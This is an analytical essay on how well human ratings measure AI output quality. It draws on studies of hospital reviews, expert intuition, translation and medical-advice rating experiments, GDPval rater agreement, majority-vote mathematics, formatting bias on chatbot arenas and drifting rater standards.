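Another critic, Simonson, argued in *Imperfect Progress* that user reviews often greatly improve consumers' estimates of quality, and he questioned the study's purpose and evidence. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) replied in *Star wars* that objective performance does matter and that consumers trust average ratings far too much as a measure of it. Köcher and Köcher later replicated the weak correlation between ratings and test scores in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*. The finding therefore seems sound, but it does not show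 that ratings poorly predict whether buyers enjoy a product.

### Ratings of hospitals

Several studies have found that patients' ratings agree with clinical measures of hospital quality, even though medical care is a standard example of a credence good. Imperial College London's *Patients’ online hospital reviews reflect data on hospital outcomes* (2012) describes a comparison of 10,274 ratings on a public website with the records of English hospitals. The best-rated quarter of hospitals had death rates 5% lower and readmission rates 11% lower than the worst-rated quarter. The quarter that patients rated cleanest had 42% fewer infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, than the quarter they rated dirtiest.

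The match was therefore closest for the quality that patients could see most directly. However, the three percentages do not measure correlation, and infection rates may simply vary more between hospitals than death rates do.

American studies have found similar agreement. *The relationship between patients' perception of care and measures of hospital quality* (Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary, 2010) found correlations of 0.15 to 0.63 across 927 hospitals between patients' overall judgements and technical performance in medical and surgical care. *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared patients' scores with the safety grades of 1,390 hospitals. The average overall rating, on a five-point scale, was 3.3 at hospitals with an A and 2.2 at hospitals with a D. When Kang and colleagues analysed all the patient scores together,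 a one-point higher score for nurses' communication was associated with 54% higher odds of an A.

Other results are weaker or point the opposite way. *A cross-sectional study assessing the association between online ratings and clinical quality* compared online ratings of American hospitals with 29 clinical measures and found significant relationships for 13. Better ratings accompanied better care in only eight of those. Abdalla, Pavlova and Groot (2023), in *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care*, found that Saudi hospitals with better patient scores had fewer infections and readmissions, but found no significant relationship with deaths. A review, *Elements of patient satisfaction*, cites a study by Fenton and colleagues in which the most satisfied patients spent more on prescriptions and were more likely to die. This shows that one patient's satisfaction can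 be a poor guide to that patient's prospects, but it does not show that satisfaction is harmful, because very ill patients may receive more attention and be more grateful for it.

### When visible qualities indicate hidden ones

The difference between hospitals and car seats probably depends on how the visible qualities relate to the hidden ones. Patients cannot observe a hospital's infection rate, but they notice dirty bathrooms, nurses who do not answer calls and confusing discharge instructions. These faults are evidence of hidden ones, because poor cleaning can spread infections and confusing instructions can bring a patient back to the hospital. The softness of a car seat's cover is unrelated to what happens in a crash.

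Ratings of individual doctors fit this explanation. *Social Media and Rating Sites as Tools to Understanding Quality of Care* reports that differences between doctors' ratings on one website mostly reflected punctuality and staff, which may have no bearing on how safe an operation is. Another study in the review found that surgeons' ratings did not rise with the number of operations they performed, a rough indicator of skill.

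The explanation is an inference, since the studies of hospitals and products did not test it against alternatives. One result from Kang and colleagues fits it badly. In their combined analysis, cleanliness had no clear relationship of its own with safety grades, and hospitals with higher scores for doctors' communication had lower odds of an A. They advise caution because the patient scores overlap so heavily that the analysis may not separate their effects properly. They also lacked the data to adjust for how ill each hospital's patients were.

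An analyst therefore has to assess each quality of an AI output separately before using a rating of one quality as evidence about another. With the booking program, the analyst could ask users about the layout, compare their reports of the program's behaviour with test results, and have a specialist inspect its security. If the more secure programs received higher ratings, users' votes would be indirect evidence about security. The analyst would then have to repeat the comparison for other models, because a model can learn to write tidy code without learning to write secure code. An overall vote cannot replace these separate assessments, since two programs may receive equal votes when one is tidier and the other is faster.

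### Cheaper checks

A quality can change class when checking becomes easier. If a reliable security scanner costs almost nothing, the owner of the bicycle shop can run it before using the program, and much of what was a credence quality becomes a search quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer similarly note that a patient with a medical education may be able to tell whether a treatment is necessary, and so may face no credence problem.

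The objection is correct, and it follows from defining credence qualities by how hard they are to judge. Whether a program's security is a credence quality depends on who judges it, with what tools, and when. An analyst who relies on users' ratings should therefore ask what those users could check when they voted and whether they checked it, since a security scanner can affect the votes only if someone runs it.

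Tools also help users check some credence qualities more than others. A scanner looks for the kinds of flaw its makers anticipated, and the shop's owner may be unable to judge how thorough it is, so they have to trust the scanner much as they previously trusted the chatbot. Better tests can reduce uncertainty about what someone needs, for instance by showing whether an appendix is inflamed before a surgeon removes it. They are less useful for showing what would have happened if the user had followed different advice.

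## What the rater knows and whether feedback corrects them

A security scanner's report helps only raters who can understand it. Two raters can judge the same evidence differently because one knows more, and it isn't always obvious which one. Psychologists have long studied when years of practice make people's judgement accurate and when they only make people more confident.

### Two conditions for accurate judgement

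Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, approached this question from opposite sides. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement. Gary Klein had studied people whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders who noticed signs that a house was about to collapse. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. In their view, a quick judgement deserves trust under two conditions:

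1. The environment offers valid cues. Something the person can observe is reliably related to what they are trying to judge.
2. The person has had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how they knew. Infected babies show early signs, and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to recognise those signs.

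Picking underpriced stocks from public information fails the first condition, because the price would already reflect any valid cue. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point about long-term political forecasts, citing a study by Tetlock in which highly educated, experienced experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

A person's confidence does not show whether the conditions hold. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt no less certain.

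People are sometimes sure of a wrong answer because they have answered an easier question without noticing. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a student who read fluently at four. When asked to guess her final university grades, most people name grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. Similarly, a rater asked which of two answers is more accurate may instead pick the one that was easier to follow.

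Both conditions concern intuitive judgement. A rater who looks up the date when the Earth is closest to the Sun needs no trained intuition about astronomy. The conditions matter most when raters decide quickly, as many arena voters probably do, or when they cannot look up the answer.

### Kind and wicked environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it provides plentiful, accurate feedback that links outcomes to the judgements behind them, and "wicked" if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a New York physician of the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages by feeling patients' tongues. The physician was infecting the patients with his hands, so his predictions came true and each new case seemed to confirm his method.

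*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes the problem as a mismatch between the setting in which people learn something and the setting in which they apply it. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed. Similarly, a chatbot user never sees what would have happened if they had used the answer they rejected.

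A mismatch can also arise when the world changes. In another of their examples, a manager keeps trusting graduates of a local university without realising that it has lowered its admission standards. Similarly, people who learned to judge computer-generated text when it was often clumsy may have noticed that awkward sentences went with mistakes. Today's models usually make their mistakes in fluent sentences, so a rater who still treats fluency as a sign of accuracy is using an outdated cue. Hogarth and colleagues point out that more observations may not help when a mismatch is systematic.

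### Tasks in which experts do well

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about how skilled experts are partly because they studied different kinds of work. Researchers who studied decisions looked mainly at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and found that experts performed poorly, while those who studied thinking found skill in fields such as physics.

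In Shanteau's lists of occupations, as summarised by Kahneman and Klein, experts performed well as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. They performed badly as stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and personnel selectors. Good performance was more common where outcomes were predictable, feedback was available and the thing being judged stayed the same while the expert examined it. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have largely agreed since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

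The lists resemble Israel's scale of specificity. A grain inspector, like the engine mechanic, works to a stated standard, while an admissions officer, like the educational counsellor, has to predict how a young person will develop. Israel's scale describes the work, but Kahneman and Klein add a requirement about the worker's history. A new grain inspector, for example, has a highly specific task but hasn't yet had the practice to become skilled at it.

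Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule among professionals. Experts may not notice where their skill ends, because success at familiar tasks makes them confident about the rest of the job. A job title is therefore weak evidence that someone can rate a particular AI output. A company that hires doctors to rate medical answers still needs to find out which judgements those doctors have made often and seen corrected.

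### A paid rater and a programmer

Suppose a paid rater compares 50 pairs of chatbot answers a day on history, diet, tax and grammar. The company never tells her which of her choices were right, and for most pairs it does not know. After a year she has made more than 10,000 judgements. She will be faster and probably more confident, but she has had no chance to learn which features accurate answers tend to have.

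Her company may give her another kind of feedback, such as a monthly score for how often she agrees with the other raters. This feedback is rapid and clear, but it teaches her to predict her colleagues' ratings. If most of them prefer long answers with headings, she can raise her score by preferring them too. Her ratings become more reliable without becoming more valid. Her environment is wicked in Hogarth's sense because the feedback rewards a different skill from the one she needs.

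A programmer who reviews repairs and then runs them gets much better feedback on her judgment. She predicts whether each repair will work and finds out within seconds. After thousands of repairs, she may be able to spot a faulty one just by reading it. Her arena vote could then be informative even if she did not run the code, whereas a beginner's vote on the same two programs would mostly reflect how they look.

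A programmer who rates code is skilled only at judging what she has learned from running programs. If she has never worked on security or learned of a break-in, she has had no feedback on whether her code was safe. The repairs she learned from may also have been written by colleagues, who make different mistakes from a language model. Her vote on whether a program works deserves more weight than her vote on whether it is secure, although she may feel equally sure of both.

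### An experiment on translation

Translation is a useful test of what raters can recognise, because one screen can show all the evidence about whether a translation is faithful. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 English speakers a source text beside what appeared to be a machine translation of it. The interface appeared to translate the text into Chinese and back into English, so that people who read only English could judge the result.

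The researchers had in fact prepared every output in advance. They used two simple stories, which ChatGPT-4 had written for primary school pupils, and two complex passages, averaging 72 words per sentence, from an old English translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. ChatGPT-4 paraphrased each text to make it easy to read. A researcher then made a more faithful version of each paraphrase by restoring content that it had simplified or dropped.

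Each participant saw two texts of the same difficulty and version type, and rated the overall quality of each translation compared with its source from 1 (extremely poor) to 7 (excellent). The table gives the average ratings. Word overlap is the number of meaningful words the source and output share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Source texts | Version | Participants | Word overlap | Average quality rating |
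|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Easier to read | 80 | 0.38 | 5.27 |
| Simple | More faithful | 68 | 0.71 | 5.85 |
| Complex | Easier to read | 88 | 0.14 | 5.21 |
| Complex | More faithful | 70 | 0.45 | 5.23 |

For the simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.92). For the complex prose, the difference was 0.02 points, although the faithful version again kept much more of the source. Participants' trust in the system, on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged 7.4 for the faithful version of the simple stories and 6.7 for the readable one, with no reliable difference for the complex prose.

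Mao and colleagues conclude that people can see a source without being able to use it to evaluate an output. A participant who could not work out what Marcus Aurelius meant was unlikely to notice what the paraphrase left out. Automatic measures that compare an output with its source detected the difference.

The ratings do not prove that participants judged the complex texts badly. A reader might notice that a paraphrase had dropped some of the philosophy and still accept the loss in return for prose they could understand. Because participants answered a single question about overall quality, their ratings cannot show whether they missed the omission or accepted it. Word overlap also overstates the loss, since a paraphrase can replace a difficult word with a simple one of the same meaning. The faithful versions still scored higher on two measures that depend less on exact wording, but by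 smaller margins.

The experiment also used only two texts at each level of difficulty, and the complex ones differed from the simple ones in genre, age and length as well, so we cannot tell which of these differences mattered. The confidence interval for the complex texts runs from −0.38 to 0.41, so there could be a moderate difference in either direction. Mao and colleagues tested the two versions in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025, and did not assign people to them at random. Public attitudes to AI may have changed in between. A general change should have shifted ratings of both kinds of text, but it could have hidden a real difference for the complex ones.

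The prepared versions gave the researchers control over what participants saw, but were less realistic. A real system might produce other kinds of error, such as a reversed meaning or an invented sentence, which readers might find easier or harder to notice. Also, no participant saw both versions of a text, and a clause that appears in only one version would be easier to spot in a pairwise comparison. On the other hand, most people who need a translation cannot read the source language at all, so they know less than these participants did.

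An older study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021), compared amateurs with professionals directly by asking professional translators to mark the errors in translations that crowd workers had already scored. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, which the crowd scores had not shown. Some automatic measures agreed with the professionals better than the crowd did. The systems came from a 2020 competition, before today's language models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The newer experiment suggests that lay raters still have difficulty now that translations read well, and that their difficulty depends on the text. It did not include professionals, so it cannot show how much better they would have done.

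### Medical answers and safety advice

The *Meditations* were hard to understand, and the participants probably knew it. Medical advice can mislead raters more easily because a wrong answer may be easy to understand. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people without medical expertise to evaluate answers to health questions. Doctors on an online platform wrote some of the answers. A language model wrote the rest, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy.

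Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the accurate AI answers highest, but they found the inaccurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. The model is several generations old, so the study is weak evidence of how often current chatbots are wrong. Participants' difficulty in judging the answers is less likely to have changed, because they had not seen such advice succeed or fail.

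Physicians have better opportunities to learn, but these vary by case, which fits Shanteau's mixed verdict on them. A hospital doctor who suspects appendicitis soon learns from the surgeon whether the appendix was inflamed, but a doctor who reassures a patient with a cough may never hear that another clinic later found something serious. Physicians' ratings should therefore be more accurate for some kinds of medical answer than for others, and an average across all kinds would hide the difference.

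In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots advise people whose partners use technology to spy on or harass them. They collected questions, such as how to find tracking software on a phone, from online forums and earlier research, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for victims of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Two researchers judged 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, using about three authoritative sources for each question, and found 86% lacking in at least one respect.

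Some of the errors would be hard for most users to recognise. The chatbots recommended VPNs, which hide a user's internet address, as protection against spyware already installed on the phone. They did not mention that spyware can sometimes survive a factory reset. They also suggested radio detectors for finding hidden devices, although earlier research had found these largely ineffective. A person who sweeps the house with such a detector and hears nothing will probably conclude that there are no hidden devices. But the detector is also silent when it misses a device, so the feedback makes the bad advice look correct.

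Prakash and colleagues then asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be. Aimee received the best average scores on both questions, although its lead over Claude and GPT-4o was not statistically significant. The experts had judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share of the four, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. Participants' ratings of the answers that the experts considered perfect did not differ significantly from their ratings of the rest, but there were only 22 such answers, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

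The two groups rated different qualities, and an answer can be easy to follow but unsafe, so the survivors' ratings don't show that they were poor judges. The experts deliberately left it to people with experience of abuse to judge whether advice was practical. One participant explained that getting her own phone plan would be difficult because her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why she wanted one. Participants raised the fear of provoking an abuser 72 times, and the experts independently listed the same danger among the warnings most often missing from answers.

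The safety figures also need some care, because many of the answers judged unsafe left out a warning but recommended nothing dangerous in itself. The experts examined 139 of GPT-4o's answers but only 43 of Aimee's, so the two safety percentages come from different sets of questions. Even so, a developer who chose between these chatbots on users' confidence alone could easily have picked the one whose answers experts considered least safe. A better evaluation would ask specialists whether the advice works and ask survivors whether they could carry it out.

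### When professionals disagree

If experts rate some qualities better, a developer might hire them to rate everything. GDPval, a set of work tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, comes close to this. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a sales forecast. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

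The professionals agreed with each other about 71% of the time. If one ignores ties, tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement. At least three quite different situations would produce 71%:

- Every task has a better answer, and each professional independently identifies it about 82% of the time. Two of them then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.82² + 0.18², or about 71%, of cases.
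- In 42% of tasks the better answer is obvious to everyone. In the other 58% the two are equally good and professionals choose at random, so they agree on half of those.
- About 82% of professionals always prefer a short report and 18% always prefer a detailed one, and each task offers one of each.

In the first situation, disagreement shows error. In the second, it shows that the choice does not matter much. In the third, everyone judges well by their own standard, and each report is good for different readers. The agreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish the three situations, and real tasks probably mix them.

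Asking the same professional to repeat a comparison some weeks later would help distinguish a reliable preference, such as one for short reports, from a guess, which may change. Kahneman and Klein describe inconsistency as a major weakness of informal judgement. They cite a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test scores. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula that imitated the clinician's judgements. Because the formulas were consistent, they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. At least some disagreement in work of that kind comes from error.

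Repeating the ratings cannot show whether a consistent preference is sound or mistaken. To find out, someone has to ask the professionals for their reasons or find a criterion to check their ratings against. If two accountants disagree because one has overlooked a tax rule, the rule settles the matter. But two editors who disagree about whether a report should open with its conclusion or its evidence may both be right, and the developer needs to know who will read the report.

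These differences affect how to read GDPval's results. In the original tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in just under half of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. If professionals pick the better work only about 82% of the time, a model whose work was always better would still lose some comparisons, and a score in the eighties might be near the highest this method can measure. If the disagreement comes from stable preferences instead, the remaining losses may mean that the model serves some clients less well than others, which a developer could try to fix.

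How well the scores reflect quality also depends on whether the professionals have seen how their own past work turned out. A forecaster eventually sees the actual sales, while a lawyer may draft hundreds of contracts without learning whether a particular clause would hold up in court. Both can have 14 years' experience and recognise what their profession considers good work, but the forecaster has had far more chances to discover when that standard is wrong.

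## Random error, shared error and what more votes can fix

A company that doubts one lawyer's opinion of a contract clause can ask a hundred more. If the first lawyer was tired and misread the clause, the others will probably outvote them. But if none of the lawyers has learned how courts treat such a clause, they may all give the same wrong answer.

### A model of one vote

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, explain how to preserve green beans in jars, and a rater says which explanation is better. A simple model splits the difference that the rater perceives into three parts:

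perceived difference = V + wP + e

- V is the difference in visible quality, such as how clearly each answer describes the steps.
- P is the difference in presentation, such as bold headings, and w is the weight that raters give to presentation.
- e is random error, which varies from rater to rater and averages zero. It covers misread sentences, slips of the mouse and personal quirks.

V and P are both A's value minus B's, so positive numbers favour A, and the rater votes for A if the total is above zero. The true difference in quality has a different formula:

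true difference = V + H

H is the difference in hidden quality, which the rater does not detect. For example, one of the explanations might leave out the pressure canner, which is needed because boiling water is not hot enough to kill the spores that cause botulism. A rater who has never preserved beans won't notice the omission. An experienced rater would, so for that rater the omission belongs in V.

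Averaging over many raters shrinks only the random error. If e has a standard deviation of σ for one rater, its average over n independent raters has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so 100 raters cut it to a tenth and 10,000 to a hundredth. V and wP stay the same, so with enough raters the average perceived difference is V + wP, which differs from the true value by wP − H. This is a shared error, because it pushes many raters in the same direction.

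If the random error follows a logistic curve, the model becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, with V + wP as the difference between the two scores. An arena's scores therefore include the weight its voters give to presentation and leave out anything those voters cannot detect.

### How often a majority is right

Suppose e follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and A's explanation is slightly clearer, so V is 0.25. If the answers look alike and neither has a hidden fault, each rater has about a 60% chance of picking the better answer, because about 60% of that curve lies below 0.25.

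Now suppose B has bold headings and a neat table, so P is −0.75, and raters give presentation a weight of 0.5. The average perceived difference falls to 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, and each rater picks the better answer only 45% of the time.

For an odd number n of independent raters who are each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is the sum, from k = (n + 1)/2 to n, of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

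where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. With three raters at 60%, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The table gives the results for larger groups.

| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
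|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.07% |

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. A majority becomes more accurate as it grows if each voter is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If raters are each right 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 picks the better answer only about seven times in 10,000. Large numbers of votes are most useful when raters are only just better than chance. A majority of 101 raters who are each right 60% of the time is correct 98% of the time, and matching that with raters who are right 51% of the time would take about 10,500 of them.

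A hidden fault can mislead a majority even if nobody cares about presentation. Suppose the answers look alike again, but A leaves out the pressure canner, so H is −1. The true difference is then 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, which makes B much better. Raters who don't know about botulism still prefer A 60% of the time, so a majority vote among 101 of them favors the dangerous instructions 98% of the time.

Real sets of prompts mix easy and misleading cases. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time on four-fifths of the prompts and 45% of the time on the rest, so that one rater is right 57% of the time overall. A majority of 101 raters would be right on 81.5% of the prompts, but a majority of 1,001 would be right on only 80%, because the extra votes mostly make mistakes on the misleading prompts more certain. A calculation that used only the 57% average would wrongly predict that the majority of 1,001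 is almost always right.

The usual margin of error on a leaderboard estimates only how much a score would change with another sample of similar votes. It shrinks as votes accumulate, no matter how large the shared error is.

### Votes between similar models

The table assumes that random error is equally large for every pair of answers. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) present evidence that it is smaller when two models are closely related. They analysed 1.8 million Arena votes, with the pairs of models sorted by family relationship. One pair was Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, a larger model from the same generation. Based on how both models did against the same other models, the larger one should have won 60.3% of the votes between them, excluding ties. It won 64.7% of those 7,797 votes.

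Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The factor was 1.26 for models of different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Each factor multiplies the logarithm of the odds, so a factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. A smaller set of newer votes showed an effect in the same direction, but with less certainty.

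The classical explanation is that each answer has its own random error, and the two errors partly cancel if the answers are alike. A voter who dislikes chatty openings will mark down both Llama models, so the dislike hardly affects the choice between them. If each error has variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). If the errors of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

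Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard. It matters more to a developer checking whether a new version beats the old one, because the scores make the two look more evenly matched than direct votes do. Voters also declare ties in 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. If the developer counts those ties, the factor for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.21.

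Reducing random error makes the outcome of a majority vote more certain, but not necessarily more accurate. In the bold-headings example, reducing it by a factor of 1.37 would lower each rater's chance of picking the better answer from 45% to 43%. A majority of 101 raters would then be right about 8% of the time instead of 16%.

### Style as a bias or a sign of quality

Researchers can measure the weight voters give to presentation only indirectly, for example by counting bold phrases and checking whether answers with more of them win. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did this with 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They left out ties, measured only the text on screen when the user voted, and added differences in formatting, length and language to the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula also included a score for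 each of 116 models, which prevents a model's general popularity from being counted as an effect of its usual style.

Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. An answer that used one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and one with a vocabulary more varied by the same margin had 16.8% higher odds. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, these differences would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54%, respectively. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, so that length alone would not make an answer seem repetitive.

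The other estimates were harder to interpret because long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text. Even the estimate for bold depended on which other features the formula included. It was 27% with bold alone, 19% with the other kinds of formatting added, and 11% with length and language added as well.

A link between bold text and votes does not prove bias. Suppose answers with more bold text are also more complete in ways that the researchers did not measure, so that each unit of P comes with b units of visible quality. The votes then depend on (w + b)P, and the researchers can estimate only the sum of w and b from the data. Adjusting the ranking for bold text removes a bias if b is zero, but it removes a sign of quality if w is zero.

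Some results suggest that both are present. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning in programming tasks and 6% lower odds in writing tasks. Voters may have responded to whether the formatting was useful, since a code block makes a program easier to copy but has no purpose in a letter. However, Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks using a keyword list that nobody had checked against human judgement.

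Extra length was also linked to 45% higher odds of winning when answers were short, but only 6% higher odds when they were long. This would make sense if longer answers are often more complete, because short answers are more likely to lack something. But a simple preference for length could also weaken as answers grow.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after one message, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. Voters may rely less on formatting once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But users decide for themselves whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in their tasks or patience.

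The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. To test whether the new ranking was better, Zilinskas and colleagues compared it with seven tests of capability. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score and covered 38 of the models. The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72, compared with 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment.

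Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven tests, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore did not show whether adjusted rankings measure capability better or worse than raw ones. The comparison was weak, since each test covered only 10 to 38 of the models and the Epoch index did not include GPT-5.3. The tests also measured skills such as mathematics and programming, while many of the votes were about explanations and letters. Compar:IA nevertheless adjusts its public leaderboard by default. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

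An experiment could separate w from b by showing voters the same text with and without bold. A preference for the bold version might still be justified if bold text helps people find what they need. Researchers could test that by measuring, for example, how quickly readers find the right step in the instructions.

### Standards that rise over time

Absolute ratings are open to a further shared error because they depend on the rater's standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* gives a simple model of this for arenas. Each voter has a threshold, which is the lowest quality they will accept. They press "both are bad" if neither answer seems to reach it, and otherwise choose the one that seems better. Suppose the answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5.5 chooses the first. If the threshold rises to 6.5, the same voter rejects both, although neither answer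 has changed.

The study tested whether this had happened on Chatbot Arena, using 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Every vote compared models with fixed versions, such as dated releases that the developer had promised not to alter. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

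Over the 7.4 months of 2024 covered by the data, the share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair rose by about 14 points. But when voters chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start (the 95% confidence interval for the change was −1.9 to 1.9 points).

The rise was almost as large after the study adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions are unlikely to explain most of it. When the study compared each voter's votes with their own earlier ones, the rise was 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also more likely to reject both answers from a given pair in their first vote. This suggests that voters had become used to better AI elsewhere, although the site did not record what else they used. It is also unclear from the votes whether people had raised their threshold or learned to notice more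 faults.

A developer who watches only absolute ratings could easily misread such a drift. Of 18 fixed models with enough votes to analyze separately, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse. Developers can correct for this by keeping some fixed models in the evaluation as a reference. For each model, the study estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not involve it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in the rejection rate from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. If users reject an unchanged model's answers five points more often than last year, and the same is true of the reference models, the developer has no reason to think the model has deteriorated.

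The correction also removes a real drop in satisfaction. People who now expect more from AI are less satisfied with an old model, so a company that wants to measure its customers' current satisfaction needs the uncorrected figure. Similarly, a developer who pools "acceptable" labels from 2023 and 2024 as training data mixes two standards.

When raters compare two answers, any standard they apply equally to both cancels out, which is probably why the rankings held steady. A preference for bold text does not cancel out, because one answer usually has more of it than the other, so rankings can hold steady and still consistently favor answers with more bold text.

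### What users expect of a model

People who rate a product usually know which model they are using, unlike Arena voters. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's description affects its ratings. Each of 162 participants saw a page that named a model and scored its abilities, then used one of six GPT or Claude models. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a more capable model than the one they would use for another third, and described a less capable one for the rest. They all used the chatbot to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

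Before using the chatbot, participants who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. Using the chatbot narrowed this gap. Morabito and colleagues report that it did not fully close, but they did not test whether chance could explain the remaining difference.

The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model participants actually used. The quality of the work also did not predict how their impressions changed. Impressions improved when participants said the model had exceeded their expectations and when they had become more confident working with it.

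Errors in the quality scores could have hidden a real link with quality, although the same scores did show differences between the models. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human judges, with an average correlation of 0.30. The human judges agreed with each other no better. The questions about impressions and expectations also overlap, so it is unsurprising that impressions improve when a model exceeds expectations.

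Morabito and colleagues suggest that data from public leaderboards partly measure expectations too. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because arena votes are blind unless voters can recognise a model from its style. The findings apply more directly to satisfaction surveys and to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in a product. If an advertisement reaches every user and makes them expect more, it affects all of their ratings, and collecting more ratings would not cancel the effect.

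The direction of the effect depends on what people are asked. Those who had read the flattering description began with a higher opinion of the model, but on the task with the initials they were less likely to say it had exceeded their expectations. Heavy advertising could therefore raise a model's ratings for intelligence while lowering its ratings for satisfaction.

### Answers without a settled preference

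Sometimes a rater has no real opinion about an output. One person in PRISM, a public collection of ratings, scored the same stock greeting from a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares such ratings with the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that, on many policy issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were almost unrelated. Converse called these answers "non-attitudes", because people who held no view had answered only because someone asked.

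Other raters form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Another person in PRISM gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues think the rater probably noticed a different quality each time.

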